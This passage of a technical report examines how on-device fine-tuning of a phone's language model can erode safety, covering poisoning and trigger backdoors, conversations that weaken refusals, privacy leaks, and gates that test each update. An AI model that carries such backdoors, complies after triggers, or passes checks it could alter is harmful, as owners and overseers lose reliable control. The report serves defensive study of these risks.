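| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After school mathematics |
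|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one. The failures were not limited to dangerous requests. After one step on Alpaca, the fragile Llama also did badly on tests of honesty and privacy. Its accuracy on trivia questions in the honesty test fell from 54.9 to 8.1 per cent, and in the privacy test it revealed all the information it had previously withheld. Updating on mathematics examples had a much weaker effect. With steps a tenth of the size, the team could not produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterwards.

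These experiments prove that such models can exist but don't show how common they are. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces them, and their ordinary Llama stayed stable throughout. They do think milder versions, in which safety fails after many harmless updates, may arise naturally, and Bach and colleagues' results suggest they can.

For a model on a phone, a safety result applies only to the version tested, so the update gate has to repeat the safety tests for every candidate.

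This also strengthens the case for discarding the adapter once a month and retraining from the base model. Every monthly adapter starts from the same weights, so the maker can test the update in advance by training adapters on volunteers' messages. If each night's update builds on the previous one, each phone soon has weights from which nobody has tested an update. Even with monthly retraining, the tests cover only a sample of possible updates, and any guarantee would need a provable limit on what an update can change.

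### Mixing in safety examples

The most direct defence is to include harmful requests with proper refusals in the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset reduced the share of answers with the worst rating from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent. Adding 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1 per cent, and both figures are well above the original model's 5.5 per cent. The team's explanation is that OpenAI had trained the original model with human feedback, while the added examples only taught it to imitate refusals.

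This remedy needs little time, battery power or storage on a phone. Training three times on ten examples of 200 tokens each would add 6,000 tokens. This takes 67 seconds and 0.4 per cent of the battery on the iPhone that Geyko and colleagues measured. A store of 500 such examples would take up about 400 KB.

The main danger of training a model on refusals is that it will also refuse harmless requests. In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), six models trained on about 700 refusals at a time, with no harmless requests mixed in, refused between 93 and 100 per cent of harmful requests, but also between 18.6 and 99.2 per cent of harmless ones. The training examples therefore need to include normal answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

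Safety examples also cover only what their writer thought of. A set about weapons and drugs may not stop the model from drafting a message that gives away a bank code. The maker should choose examples that suit the product and keep a separate test set that the phone never trains on.

### Restricting weights and penalising change

Another approach is to stop the adapter from changing the parts of the network that refusals depend on. SaLoRA does this by projecting the adapter's changes away from a set of directions linked to safety. In the experiment where ordinary LoRA raised the Llama model's refusals from 82 to 95 per cent, SaLoRA raised them to 99. SaLoRA defends against accidental damage, but only weakly against deliberate poisoning. When 5 per cent of the training data was harmful, the model still complied with 84 per cent of harmful requests, compared with at least 94 per cent with ordinary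 LoRA.

O-LoRA makes each new adapter change the model in directions at right angles to those of earlier adapters. In Bach and colleagues' comparison, it cut unsafe answers by roughly half and added only 3 per cent to the training time. Task performance rose by 4.6 points on Qwen3 but fell by 3.4 on Qwen2.5. A matrix with 2,000 columns has only 2,000 directions at right angles to one another, so a phone that added an adapter of rank 8 every night would run out of new directions after 250 nights.

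Retention terms, which penalise changes during training, did less well. In Bach and colleagues' tests, the KL penalty made almost no difference to safety and increased training time by 42 per cent. EWC improved safety on Qwen2.5 but barely helped on Llama. On a second, more varied set of attacks, 31.0 per cent of the Llama model's answers were unsafe with EWC, compared with 27.8 per cent with ordinary training.

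This matters for the phone because the plan for limiting forgetting relies on a KL penalty computed on general texts, such as a medical report or a piece about Cinderella, which contain no refusals. The penalty can be expected to preserve behaviour only on text similar to those. The maker should therefore add harmful requests, with the base model's own refusals, to the texts. This would take about as much computation as the safety examples above, plus a run of the frozen model. Nobody appears to have tested it on a phone.

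Penalties can also stop working as training continues. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a penalty on the internal features linked to misalignment. By the second pass over the data, the misalignment had returned by another route. A hard projection, which removes the relevant directions instead of penalising them, still worked after a second pass. For a device that trains every night, this is a reason to prefer firm limits to penalties, provided the maker has found the right directions.

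### A separate frozen filter

All of these remedies try to keep the updated model safe. A filter adds protection in case they fail. It is a second model that reads each request and draft response and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Its weights never change, so training the main model can't weaken it, and the maker's tests of it remain valid as long as the drafts resemble those in the tests.

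The difficulty is memory. The version of Llama Guard that both Bach's and Bakman's teams used as a judge has 8 billion weights, which would take up about 4.5 GB at four bits, far more than the phone's own language model. A filter with half a billion weights would need about 0.3 GB, but would presumably miss more.

The phone could instead use its base model as the filter, by switching the adapter off and asking whether the draft is acceptable. The weights are already in memory, so the check mainly adds the time needed to read each draft a second time. A maker might improve the filter with a soft prompt, a short list of trained numbers placed before the text. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), soft prompts gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than LoRA adapters and needed less than 1 per cent more memory. Those experiments used soft prompts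 to make a model's own answers safer, so the maker would have to check that they also help the base model judge drafts. Using a soft prompt on the updated model itself would be riskier, because the prompt is fitted to weights that training keeps changing.

A filter will block some harmless drafts and miss some harmful ones. If it wrongly blocks 1 per cent of drafts, an owner who writes 30 messages a day will lose about two harmless drafts a week, and may switch the filter off. It will miss harm that depends on facts it doesn't have. A draft that says "yes, take two of the white ones" could be sensible or dangerous, and the request and reply don't contain enough information to tell which. Subtly bad advice, which had the strongest effect in Wang and colleagues' experiments, is hard for a filter to recognise for the same reason.

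For the reply-drafting phone, the best first choices are using the base model as a filter and including a few safety examples in each training run, since both take little compute and they fail in different ways. Gradient selection should not be used until someone has shown that it preserves the owner's style.

A text filter would not detect a robot's dangerous movements. The equivalent safeguard for a robot is a set of fixed limits on speed, force and reach in its controller, outside any network that learns.

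## Poisoned data and private data

Training on ordinary messages can weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident. In data poisoning, an outsider deliberately gets text into the training data to weaken that behaviour or teach the model something else. A device that learns in the field is exposed to this because whatever it reads may become training data.

If the reply-drafting phone trained on whole conversations, anyone who messaged its owner would supply training text. Computing the loss only on the owner's words removes most of that influence, but the incoming message is still part of the input and affects what the owner writes back. Someone who gets 20 replies from the owner in a day has prompted two-thirds of that day's training data. The owner may also paste in someone else's text.

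An assistant that learns from web pages is more exposed to poisoning, and restricting it to reputable sites doesn't fully solve the problem. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how outsiders can place text on pages they don't own or run. Comment sections are an obvious way to do this.

### What happened to Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the account began repeating users' offensive remarks within hours and later produced its own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated group of users. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Peter Lee, who led Microsoft Research, said the group had exploited a vulnerability.

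It is unclear how much Tay, the Microsoft chatbot often described as having been taught racism by its users, learned from them. Microsoft claimed on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". But repeating a remark requires no learning, and the offensive posts that Tay composed could have come from text in the current conversation or from stored replies. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a technical account that settles whether conversations changed the model's weights. The case is good evidence that strangers will try to corrupt a public chatbot within a day, but it reveals little about what weight updates do.

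### How few bad examples matter

More recent experiments measure the effect of poisoning on weights directly. In many, researchers plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though these made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

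Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and mixing them with 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well as before on standard tests of ability.

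Developers therefore can't rely on years of ordinary messages on a phone to dilute a fixed number of bad ones. But the figure of 250 poisoned documents doesn't carry over to phones, because writing gibberish is a simple behaviour and the experimenters controlled every word of those documents, while someone who messages a phone's owner controls only their own side of the exchange.

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to learning in the field, a chat service that trains an adapter on each message a user sends and keeps the adapter until the conversation ends. They ran each of 100 conversations designed to weaken refusals twice, once with training on and once with it off. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended with the model complying with a harmful request.

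| Model | Training off | Training on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 59 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 31 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13 | 23 |

The conversation alone often got the Qwen models to comply, and training added an average of 13 points across the four models. Most of that increase disappeared when the service trained on harmless text instead.

The same study compared two defences. A safety classifier that read each message before the model trained on it flagged all 100 conversations before the final request. A monitor that looked for suspicious changes in the adapter missed every successful attack on the one model where the team tried it. These results favour checking the text before the model learns from it. However, Feng and colleagues do not report how often the classifier flags harmless conversations, and the classifier has 8 billion weights, more than twice as many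 as the phone's model.

### How long the damage lasts

Unlike a malicious prompt, a malicious record in retrieval memory keeps working after the conversation ends, until someone deletes it or a program screens it out. One such program, CURATOR, cut the success rate of planted records to zero in its tests. More storage doesn't help. When Wu and colleagues kept every record and searched them all, planted records succeeded every time.

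A bad weight update cannot be deleted separately, because its effects are mixed with everything else the adapter has learned. Rolling the adapter back to an earlier version removes those effects, along with anything useful it has learned since. The phone also has to remove the poisoned messages from its replay store before it retrains, or the next night's training can repeat the bad update.

Later training on harmless data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened one that made a model switch from English to German. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found one that survived. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text on which they pretrained three models, then used clean data to train the models as assistants that issue computer commands. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the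 planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests containing the trigger. With another type of trigger, the figure was only 10.5 per cent.

Before the clean training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard ability tests, and an unpoisoned one averaged 58.3, so a phone's ability tests would probably miss such a backdoor. Deleting the adapter wouldn't remove the backdoor, because it is in the base model. A maker that builds on another company's model therefore needs to know where that model came from.

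### What local training keeps private

Training on the phone can keep the owner's messages off the maker's servers if the whole process is local. Geng and colleagues reviewed 13 methods for fine-tuning with data from people's devices and found only two whose developers had tested them on phones. One of the two, XPerT, sends the user's data to a server to prepare for the training.

The finished adapter can also leak information. If the owner backs it up, moves it to a new phone or shares it with another app, whatever it has memorized goes with it.

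Private data can also leak through the replies a model drafts. Suppose a phone's owner gives a sister the front door code when she asks how to get in, and the model on the phone trains on that exchange. If a courier later asks a similar question, the model might include the code in its draft reply. Nothing leaves the phone until the owner presses send, but training locally does not prevent this kind of leak.

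### Testing what an adapter remembers

A membership test tries to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, looking only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong:

score = total rise in log *p* ÷ total fall in log *p*

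Here *p* is the probability of the correct token. Training on a text usually raises *p* where the model guesses wrongly, even if another token remains more probable, but can raise it only a little where the model already guesses correctly. If the rises add up to 6 and the falls to 2, the score is 6/2 = 3. A high score suggests that the text was in the training data.

The team trained each model on 10,000 pieces of news text, making three passes over the data. The table shows the percentage of training texts that the test identified when it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of other texts. Random guessing would identify 1 per cent.

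| Model | Every weight trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0 | 17.6 |

LoRA greatly reduced the risk here, but its protection varied with the data. On another news collection, the test identified 46.7 per cent of the texts used to train a LoRA adapter for Llama 2.

The case closest to a phone is a Gemma model with 1 billion weights and a LoRA adapter trained on emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The test identified 1.8 per cent of the training emails at the same false-alarm rate. When given one email from the training data and one from outside it, the test scored the training email higher 72 per cent of the time. This is better than chance, but a tester could rarely be sure whether a particular email was in the training data.

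The phone's adapter could be easier to test because it trains on fewer messages and replay repeats some of them many times. In a separate experiment with a Qwen model, cutting the training set from 250,000 texts to 10,000 raised success on such pairs from 72 to 87 per cent. However, short texts produced more false alarms, and many of the owner's messages are short. According to *LoRA-Leak* (2025), access to the original pretrained model makes these tests more effective, so an adapter for a publicly available model is at greater risk.

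Extraction tests check whether a model will reproduce its training text. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) trained GPT-2 models on scientific papers, had each model write 1,000 samples, and ran a plagiarism detector on the samples. When each training text appeared 20 times, the smallest model paraphrased its training data in more than half of its samples after full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the rate of copying or paraphrasing stayed close to zero.

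This is reassuring, but the models wrote freely from an opening marker, and none of their prompts contained a question that a training text had answered, as the courier's message would. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorization increases with an adapter's rank and then levels off, which is a reason to keep the rank low.

A maker can test whether a phone's model leaks private data by adding invented door codes to volunteers' training messages. It can then use other contacts' accounts to message the volunteers and ask for the codes, and count how many of the model's draft replies reveal them.

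### Sending updates instead of messages

Federated learning, which Gboard uses to improve its shared model, works in rounds:

1. A server sends the current weights to a group of phones.
2. Each phone trains on its own data and returns the change in the weights.
3. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to phones with more data.
4. It adds the average to the shared weights and starts again.

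Federated learning could produce a better task adapter for everyone, but a personal adapter doesn't need it. There is also little practical evidence on its use with language models on phones. In Geng and colleagues' review, researchers had tested the federated methods only in simulation or on hardware such as developer boards and PCs, not on phones.

Geyko and colleagues point out that the updates can also reveal the data. Suppose a tiny model's output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, and a phone trains it on the private input (3, 5). If the loss rises by 0.2 for each unit of output, the slopes of the loss are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for *w*₁, 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for *w*₂ and 0.2 for *b*. A server that receives these slopes can divide the first two by the last and recover 3 and 5 exactly.

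Real updates combine many examples, which makes reconstruction harder but not always impossible. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In a simple version, two phones share a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The numbers cancel in the total, so the server can recover only the sum. But the server can then no longer inspect one phone's update for signs of poisoning, and in federated learning a poisoned update affects every user.

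### Differential privacy and the problem of one user

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one record from the result of training. A training method has this property if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of possible results *S*:

P(result in *S* with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in *S* without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A small ε means that the record hardly changes the odds of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. This definition covers the coin-toss reports that a maker uses to estimate drift across many phones. A phone whose drift is over the limit reports yes with a probability of ¾, and any other phone does so with a probability of ¼. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero.

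In training, the usual method shortens each record's gradient to a maximum length *C*, adds the gradients together, adds random noise and divides by the number of records, *n*. If the noise on each slope has a standard deviation of *C*, its total length after the division is about:

noise length = *C* × √(number of trained weights) ÷ *n*

For an adapter with 15 million weights, trained on 30 messages in each step, the noise is about 129 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. With 10,000 records in each step, it is 0.39 times as long. The comparison exaggerates the harm, because much of the noise falls in directions that barely affect the output. But it explains why this kind of privacy harms the model much less when the data come from a large group than when they come from one person.

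Applying differential privacy to single messages also protects owners less than they might expect. If an owner's address appears in 20 messages, the ε for the address can be 20 times as high. Protecting everything about the owner would prevent personalization, because the phone would have to produce nearly the same adapter whoever owned it. Differential privacy therefore suits federated learning, where it can hide one phone's whole contribution among thousands, but a personal adapter that stays on its owner's phone needs other protection.

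### Protecting the phone's training data

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. On the phone, defence starts when a message is saved. The phone already records where each word came from, which helps it avoid training on its own drafts. That record should also mark pasted text, identify the conversation and, later, list the adapters trained on the message. The record for a summary should include the origins of everything summarised.

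The phone can exclude untrusted text from training by leaving out pasted text and screening the incoming messages it uses as context. It can also wait a few weeks before training on the owner's replies to new contacts, which gives the owner time to block unwanted ones.

The phone should limit how much it learns even from trusted conversations. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker partly by how many batches of data they can alter and by how much. The phone can limit both by capping the number of examples from each contact and scaling down unusually large gradients.

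The cap should apply to the adapter's whole lifetime, since the number of bad examples seems to matter more than their share. A limit of 10 per cent of each night's 30 messages, or three a night, would let one contact prompt 1,095 examples in a year. If the adapter were reset each month, it would train on about 90 between resets. The cap will discard useful data if the owner writes mostly to one person, so the phone could set it higher for long-standing contacts. New contacts should also share a joint cap, because one person can open several accounts.

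The finished adapter needs the same protection as the messages. The phone should encrypt the adapter, any earlier versions of it, the replay store and the optimizer's values with a key held in secure hardware. It can leave the adapter out of backups if a new phone can retrain it from the owner's messages.

Encryption doesn't stop leaks through drafts, because the phone has to decrypt the adapter to use it. The phone can use the record of origins to warn the owner before sending if a draft contains a code or phone number that appears only in conversations with other people.

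When the owner asks to delete a message, the phone must clear it from the retrieval and replay stores, then retrain from the base model or a version that predates the message. After a year of nightly updates, three passes over the owner's remaining messages would take about ten hours on the iPhone, even without any context. With monthly adapters, the phone needs to retrain only if the message is in the current month's data, and retraining that month's adapter takes about 50 minutes.

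A contribution to a shared model is much harder to withdraw. Once the server has averaged a phone's update into weights that a million other phones use, deleting the update does not change the weights on those phones. The maker would have to retrain the shared model without that contribution and replace every copy. It should therefore explain this to owners before they agree to take part.

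## Accepting, rejecting and reversing an update

Each time a phone retrains its adapter, whether nightly, monthly or after deleting a message, it produces a new model. Bakman and colleagues proved that passing tests before an update doesn't guarantee good behaviour after it, so the phone has to test each new version before using it. It also has to be able to restore an earlier version, because some faults appear only in use.

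### From candidate to version in use

Once the reply-drafting phone has trained a candidate adapter, the rest of the update takes six steps:

1. The phone runs the candidate on fixed prompts, which stay the same for every version so that results remain comparable.
2. It runs the candidate on fresh prompts that no earlier version has faced.
3. It compares the results with those of the reference release and the current version.
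4. If the candidate passes, the phone runs it unseen beside the current version. Both draft replies to the same incoming messages, but the owner sees only the current version's drafts.
5. The phone switches to the candidate and keeps the old version.
6. It monitors the new version and rolls back if one of the triggers that the maker set in advance occurs.

Fixed prompts are good at catching sudden changes. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that runs every version of a text classifier on one stored test set. Across three updates, it flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. But fixed prompts become less informative with repeated use, even if the learner never sees them. Each round of testing keeps versions that happen to do well on those prompts, so a pass gradually reveals less about how a version handles other requests. Balachandran (2026), in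 *Pay Only for Disagreement*, lists this among the weaknesses of current practice. The maker could send a new set every month, since 300 prompts of 100 tokens each take up about 120 KB.

The simplest rule is to accept any candidate update that scores higher than the current version. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested this rule on five collections of prediction tasks and found that 12.5 to 25.6 per cent of accepted updates were false improvements, which performed the same or worse on new data. Most of these had shown only small gains. When the measured gain was half a point or less, 38 to 64 per cent of accepted updates were false improvements, compared with at most 4 per cent when it was above two points.

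Sunaryono's stricter gate selects a candidate on one part of the data and tests it on another. It estimates the uncertainty in the gain by resampling, and accepts the update only if the low end of the estimate exceeds a minimum. This reduced false improvements to at most 1.7 per cent of accepted updates. The models were conventional classifiers, and each decision used 1,800 labelled examples, far more than a phone's owner will provide. With less evidence, there is even more reason to keep the phone's current version when the gain is small.

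*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes an acceptance gate for adapters on a language model with 4 billion weights. A candidate must beat the current version, and its accuracy may fall by no more than five points on any earlier release's test set. Any check that did not run counts as failed. A phone needs that rule too, because its operating system may stop a test halfway through.

The tests should also run when something other than the adapter changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends repeating a frozen set of tests after changes to prompt templates, retrieval ranking or the documents a system uses. On the phone, an update to the software that chooses which records go into the prompt could alter drafts as much as a new adapter.

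### What the learner must not be able to change

The training program should have write access only to the candidate file, not to the tests, the pass marks, the saved versions or the off switch. This matters even if the model has no tendency to cheat, because an ordinary programming error can disable a gate.

*MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a faulty acceptance test in a system for detecting faked medical images. The system tested itself with and without each change it proposed. A five-character mistake in the scoring code made the two results tie every time, so every proposal passed for a day without anyone noticing. The developers then added a check that disregards the test if the unchanged system can't reproduce at least 70 per cent of the answers it is known to get right. The mistake went unnoticed even though the learning process couldn't change the scoring code or test sets, so write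 protection alone doesn't make a test correct.

A phone maker could also test the gate by shipping a deliberately bad adapter. If the gate accepts it, the phone should stop all updates until the maker repairs the gate.

Changes to the testing software need their own tests. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), two revisions of the software that tested a video model changed 11 and 214 test labels, even though the model and videos were the same. A gate that only required accuracy not to fall would have accepted both revisions. The maker should rerun the reference release whenever the testing software changes, and compare individual results as well as totals.

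The training program should not be able to read the test prompts either. If the phone saved test conversations in its ordinary message log, the next adapter could train on them and pass by memorizing the answers. The maker can cryptographically sign the tests and passing scores so that the phone can detect any changes. The off switch should load the base model without the adapter and work even if the adapter or the training program has crashed.

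### How many prompts a test needs

If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that it passes *n* independent test prompts without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Prompts passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
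| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The prompts must be a random sample of the requests the bound is supposed to cover. Three hundred prompts made by rewording ten requests provide little more evidence than the ten, and passing all ten gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the failure rate. A set of prompts about weapons gives no bound for requests about bank codes, so the maker has to test each important category separately.

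Allowing no failures is very strict. A candidate that fails on only 0.5 per cent of requests has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 300 prompts. The ordinary Llama model in Bakman and colleagues' experiments answered 97.5 per cent of harmful requests safely, so it would almost certainly fail such a test before any update. A more workable rule uses only prompts that the reference release handles correctly and counts the candidate's failures on them. This gives a bound on new failures within that group, not on all failures.

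The test also has to allow for repeated proposals, which, as with drift, give bad updates more chances to pass by luck. If a gate passes 5 per cent of bad updates, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. To hold that chance to 5 per cent, the gate can pass each bad update only 0.25 per cent of the time. If a bad update is one that fails on at least 1 per cent of prompts, this takes about 600 prompts without a failure. To keep the same 5 per cent limit over a year, a phone that proposes an update every month needs about 550 prompts per proposal, and one that proposes an update every night needs about 890. Retraining a rejected candidate with a different random seed counts as another proposal, because a phone that keeps retrying will eventually accept a bad update by luck.

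The time this takes depends mainly on how fast the phone writes. If each prompt and each reply is 100 tokens long, the phone reads 30,000 tokens and writes another 30,000. Reading takes less computation than training, so judging by the training speed that Geyko and colleagues measured, it should take less than six minutes. Writing is slower because the phone has to run the whole model again for each new token. At 20 tokens a second, writing the replies would take 25 minutes. That speed is an assumption, and the maker should replace it with its own measurement. If the base model then reads every prompt and reply to judge them, that adds at most another 12 minutes.

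The whole test would therefore take up to about 43 minutes, more than twice as long as the longest nightly training run but slightly less than the monthly one. The phone could cut writing to five minutes by producing only the first 20 tokens of each reply, but it would then miss drafts that open with a refusal and go on to comply.

### Running the candidate unseen

Test prompts never quite match what an owner receives, so the next step tests the candidate on real messages. To avoid running two models during the day, the phone can save incoming messages and have the candidate draft replies while the phone charges. These messages must be newer than the candidate's training data.

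Comparing two versions' answers can be informative even when nobody knows the right answers. Balachandran's method uses the fact that two versions make the same errors wherever they give the same answer, so if they differ on 2 per cent of cases, their error rates can't differ by more than 2 percentage points. When they differ more often, a person needs to judge only a sample of the cases where they disagree. In Balachandran's tests, updates that needed human labels took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled randomly chosen cases. The method applies to classification and similar tasks, not to open-ended writing.

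Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, calculated how many cases such a comparison needs. If the candidate changes no decisions it should leave alone, 172 unlabelled cases are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it changes fewer than 2 per cent of them. A phone that receives 30 messages a day would collect that many in six days. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the test needs a median of 1,070 cases, or 36 days. With a limit of 5 per cent, a candidate that makes no such changes needs at most 72 cases, or less than three days. A phone that updates nightly would therefore replace the candidate before finishing the comparison, unless it used a backlog of messages on which no version had trained.

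The phone must also not stop an ordinary statistical test at the first good result. In Usama and Qadir's simulations, an ordinary test checked after every five cases passed 33 per cent of updates whose true rate was exactly at the 2 per cent limit, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Tests designed for continuous checking passed no more than 3.3 per cent.

Drafts are also hard to compare because two differently worded replies may be equally good. Running an unchanged model with a different batch size, which slightly alters its rounding, changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of long chat answers. Under those conditions, no update could meet a limit of 5 or 10 per cent on changed answers. The phone should compare decisions that it can extract from a draft, such as whether it accepts an invitation, which day it names or whether it gives out a code. To establish which version writes better,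 the owner still has to choose between drafts without knowing which version wrote them.

### Declaring what an update may change

A useful update is supposed to change something, so the maker can't simply require that the new version behave like the old one. Usama and Qadir's solution is to declare a permitted range before training. The range is a set of inputs, such as medical questions, on which the model's decisions may change. The developer publishes a hash of the definition, a short code that would reveal any later alteration, so nobody can redraw the range afterwards. The test then measures leakage:

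leakage = the share of inputs outside the range on which the decision changes

In tests that used mainly multiple-choice questions, ordinary training was poor at confining changes to the intended subject. Medical training of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights changed 22.1 per cent of its decisions on medical questions, but also 9.9 per cent on everything else. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

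Leakage fell sharply when training included anchoring, a KL penalty for changing the current model's decisions on unlabelled questions in the same format. The table gives leakage in per cent. The news rule required the models to file science and technology stories under business.

| Model and training | Ordinary LoRA | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, medical | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 7B, legal | 9.5 | 2.2 |
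| Qwen 7B, news rule | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 8B, medical | 15.9 | 5.2 |
| Llama 8B, legal | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 8B, news rule | 30.5 | 2.7 |

Part of the improvement on the news rule came from correcting a flaw in the training data that had led the models to favour one answer letter. Anchoring also reduced the Qwen model's small gain on medical questions.

A KL penalty on generic chat text barely helped, leaving leakage of 8.4 to 30.0 per cent. The maker of the reply-drafting phone should therefore add both refusals and invented messages that call for a decision, such as an invitation or a request for a bank code, to the general texts, and penalise changes in what the model decides. This shouldn't prevent the adapter from learning the owner's style, but the maker would have to test that.

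The average change can also be small when one area has changed seriously. One anchored update, which taught false facts about certain subjects, changed 5.3 per cent of the Qwen model's decisions outside the update's range, but about 90 per cent of its decisions on neighbouring subjects. Refusals, payments and private information therefore each need a separate limit on change.

Limits also add up when each update builds on the last. If each update may change 5 per cent of decisions outside its range, 20 updates could together change all of them. Retraining the adapter from the base model each month avoids this, because the phone can compare each new adapter directly with the reference release.

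### A region of weights with a guarantee

Testing every candidate would be unnecessary for a given property if the maker could prove in advance which weights preserve it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, describe a way to do this. They look for a connected region *T* of possible weights, containing the current ones, that meets this condition:

for every set of weights in *T*, the average of φ over the task's data ≤ δ

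Here φ is a measure of bad behaviour and δ is the most the maker will tolerate. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, setting δ to 0.1 guarantees at least 90 per cent accuracy anywhere in the region. The device can then train by any method on any data, even poisoned data, and the certified property will hold as long as the weights stay in the region. If an update would take them outside it, the device moves them to the nearest point inside, a step called projection.

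The team's algorithm defines the region as a box, with a lowest and highest permitted value for each weight. It calculates the worst output that any weights in the box could produce, then makes the box as large as it can while keeping that worst case acceptable.

The two-weight model from the discussion of forgetting shows how this can limit learning. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, both weights are 1, and it correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). If the maker requires that answer to stay between 1.8 and 2.2, a box that keeps each weight between 0.9 and 1.1 guarantees it. Training on the new input (1, 0), which should give 0, would lower *w*₁ to 0, but projection returns it to 0.9. The model then gives 1.9 for the old input, which is within the required range, but its answer for the new input is 0.9, still far from 0. Weights of (0, 2) would give both correct answers, but they lie outside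 the box.

For several tasks, the program finds a box of permitted weights for each and keeps only the overlap. If a weight can vary from 0.9 to 1.1 for one task and from 1.0 to 1.3 for another, its permitted range shrinks to 1.0 to 1.1, so each new task can leave less room for learning. If the device still has examples of the earlier tasks, the program can instead find one region for all of them together.

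The guarantee also depends on how much data the maker has, since the condition concerns all the data a task might produce and the maker can test only a sample. For a measure between 0 and 1, the maker has to allow for a sampling error of:

margin = √(log(1/β) ÷ 2*N*)

*N* is the number of independent examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 300 examples and β = 0.05, the margin is 7.1 points, so guaranteeing 90 per cent requires a worst-case accuracy of 97.1 per cent on the sample. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.2 points.

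Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of task:

- **Handwritten digits (MNIST):** A small network learned five pairs of digits in turn. Its accuracy was competitive with that of standard defences against forgetting, although accuracy fell as tasks accumulated in the harder versions of the test.
- **Photographs (CIFAR-10):** The team trained an image network called ResNet18 on the first task, then updated only its final part. Results were again competitive, but the guaranteed accuracy was lower than what the standard methods achieved in practice.
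- **Content moderation:** A single layer on top of a frozen language model learned to detect hate speech in one dataset, then adapted to each of five others. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the first dataset, sometimes at a small cost on the new one.
- **Language adaptation:** A similar layer learned to classify the sentiment of English text, then adapted to other languages. With three of the underlying models, accuracy on the new language was about as good as with EWC.

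Limiting how far weights can change can severely impair new learning. In one experiment with digits, accuracy on the second task averaged only 20 per cent with the basic method, but 73 per cent when the program used examples of that task in advance to decide which weights needed more freedom to change. A phone maker doesn't have its customers' future messages, although volunteers' messages might serve the same purpose.

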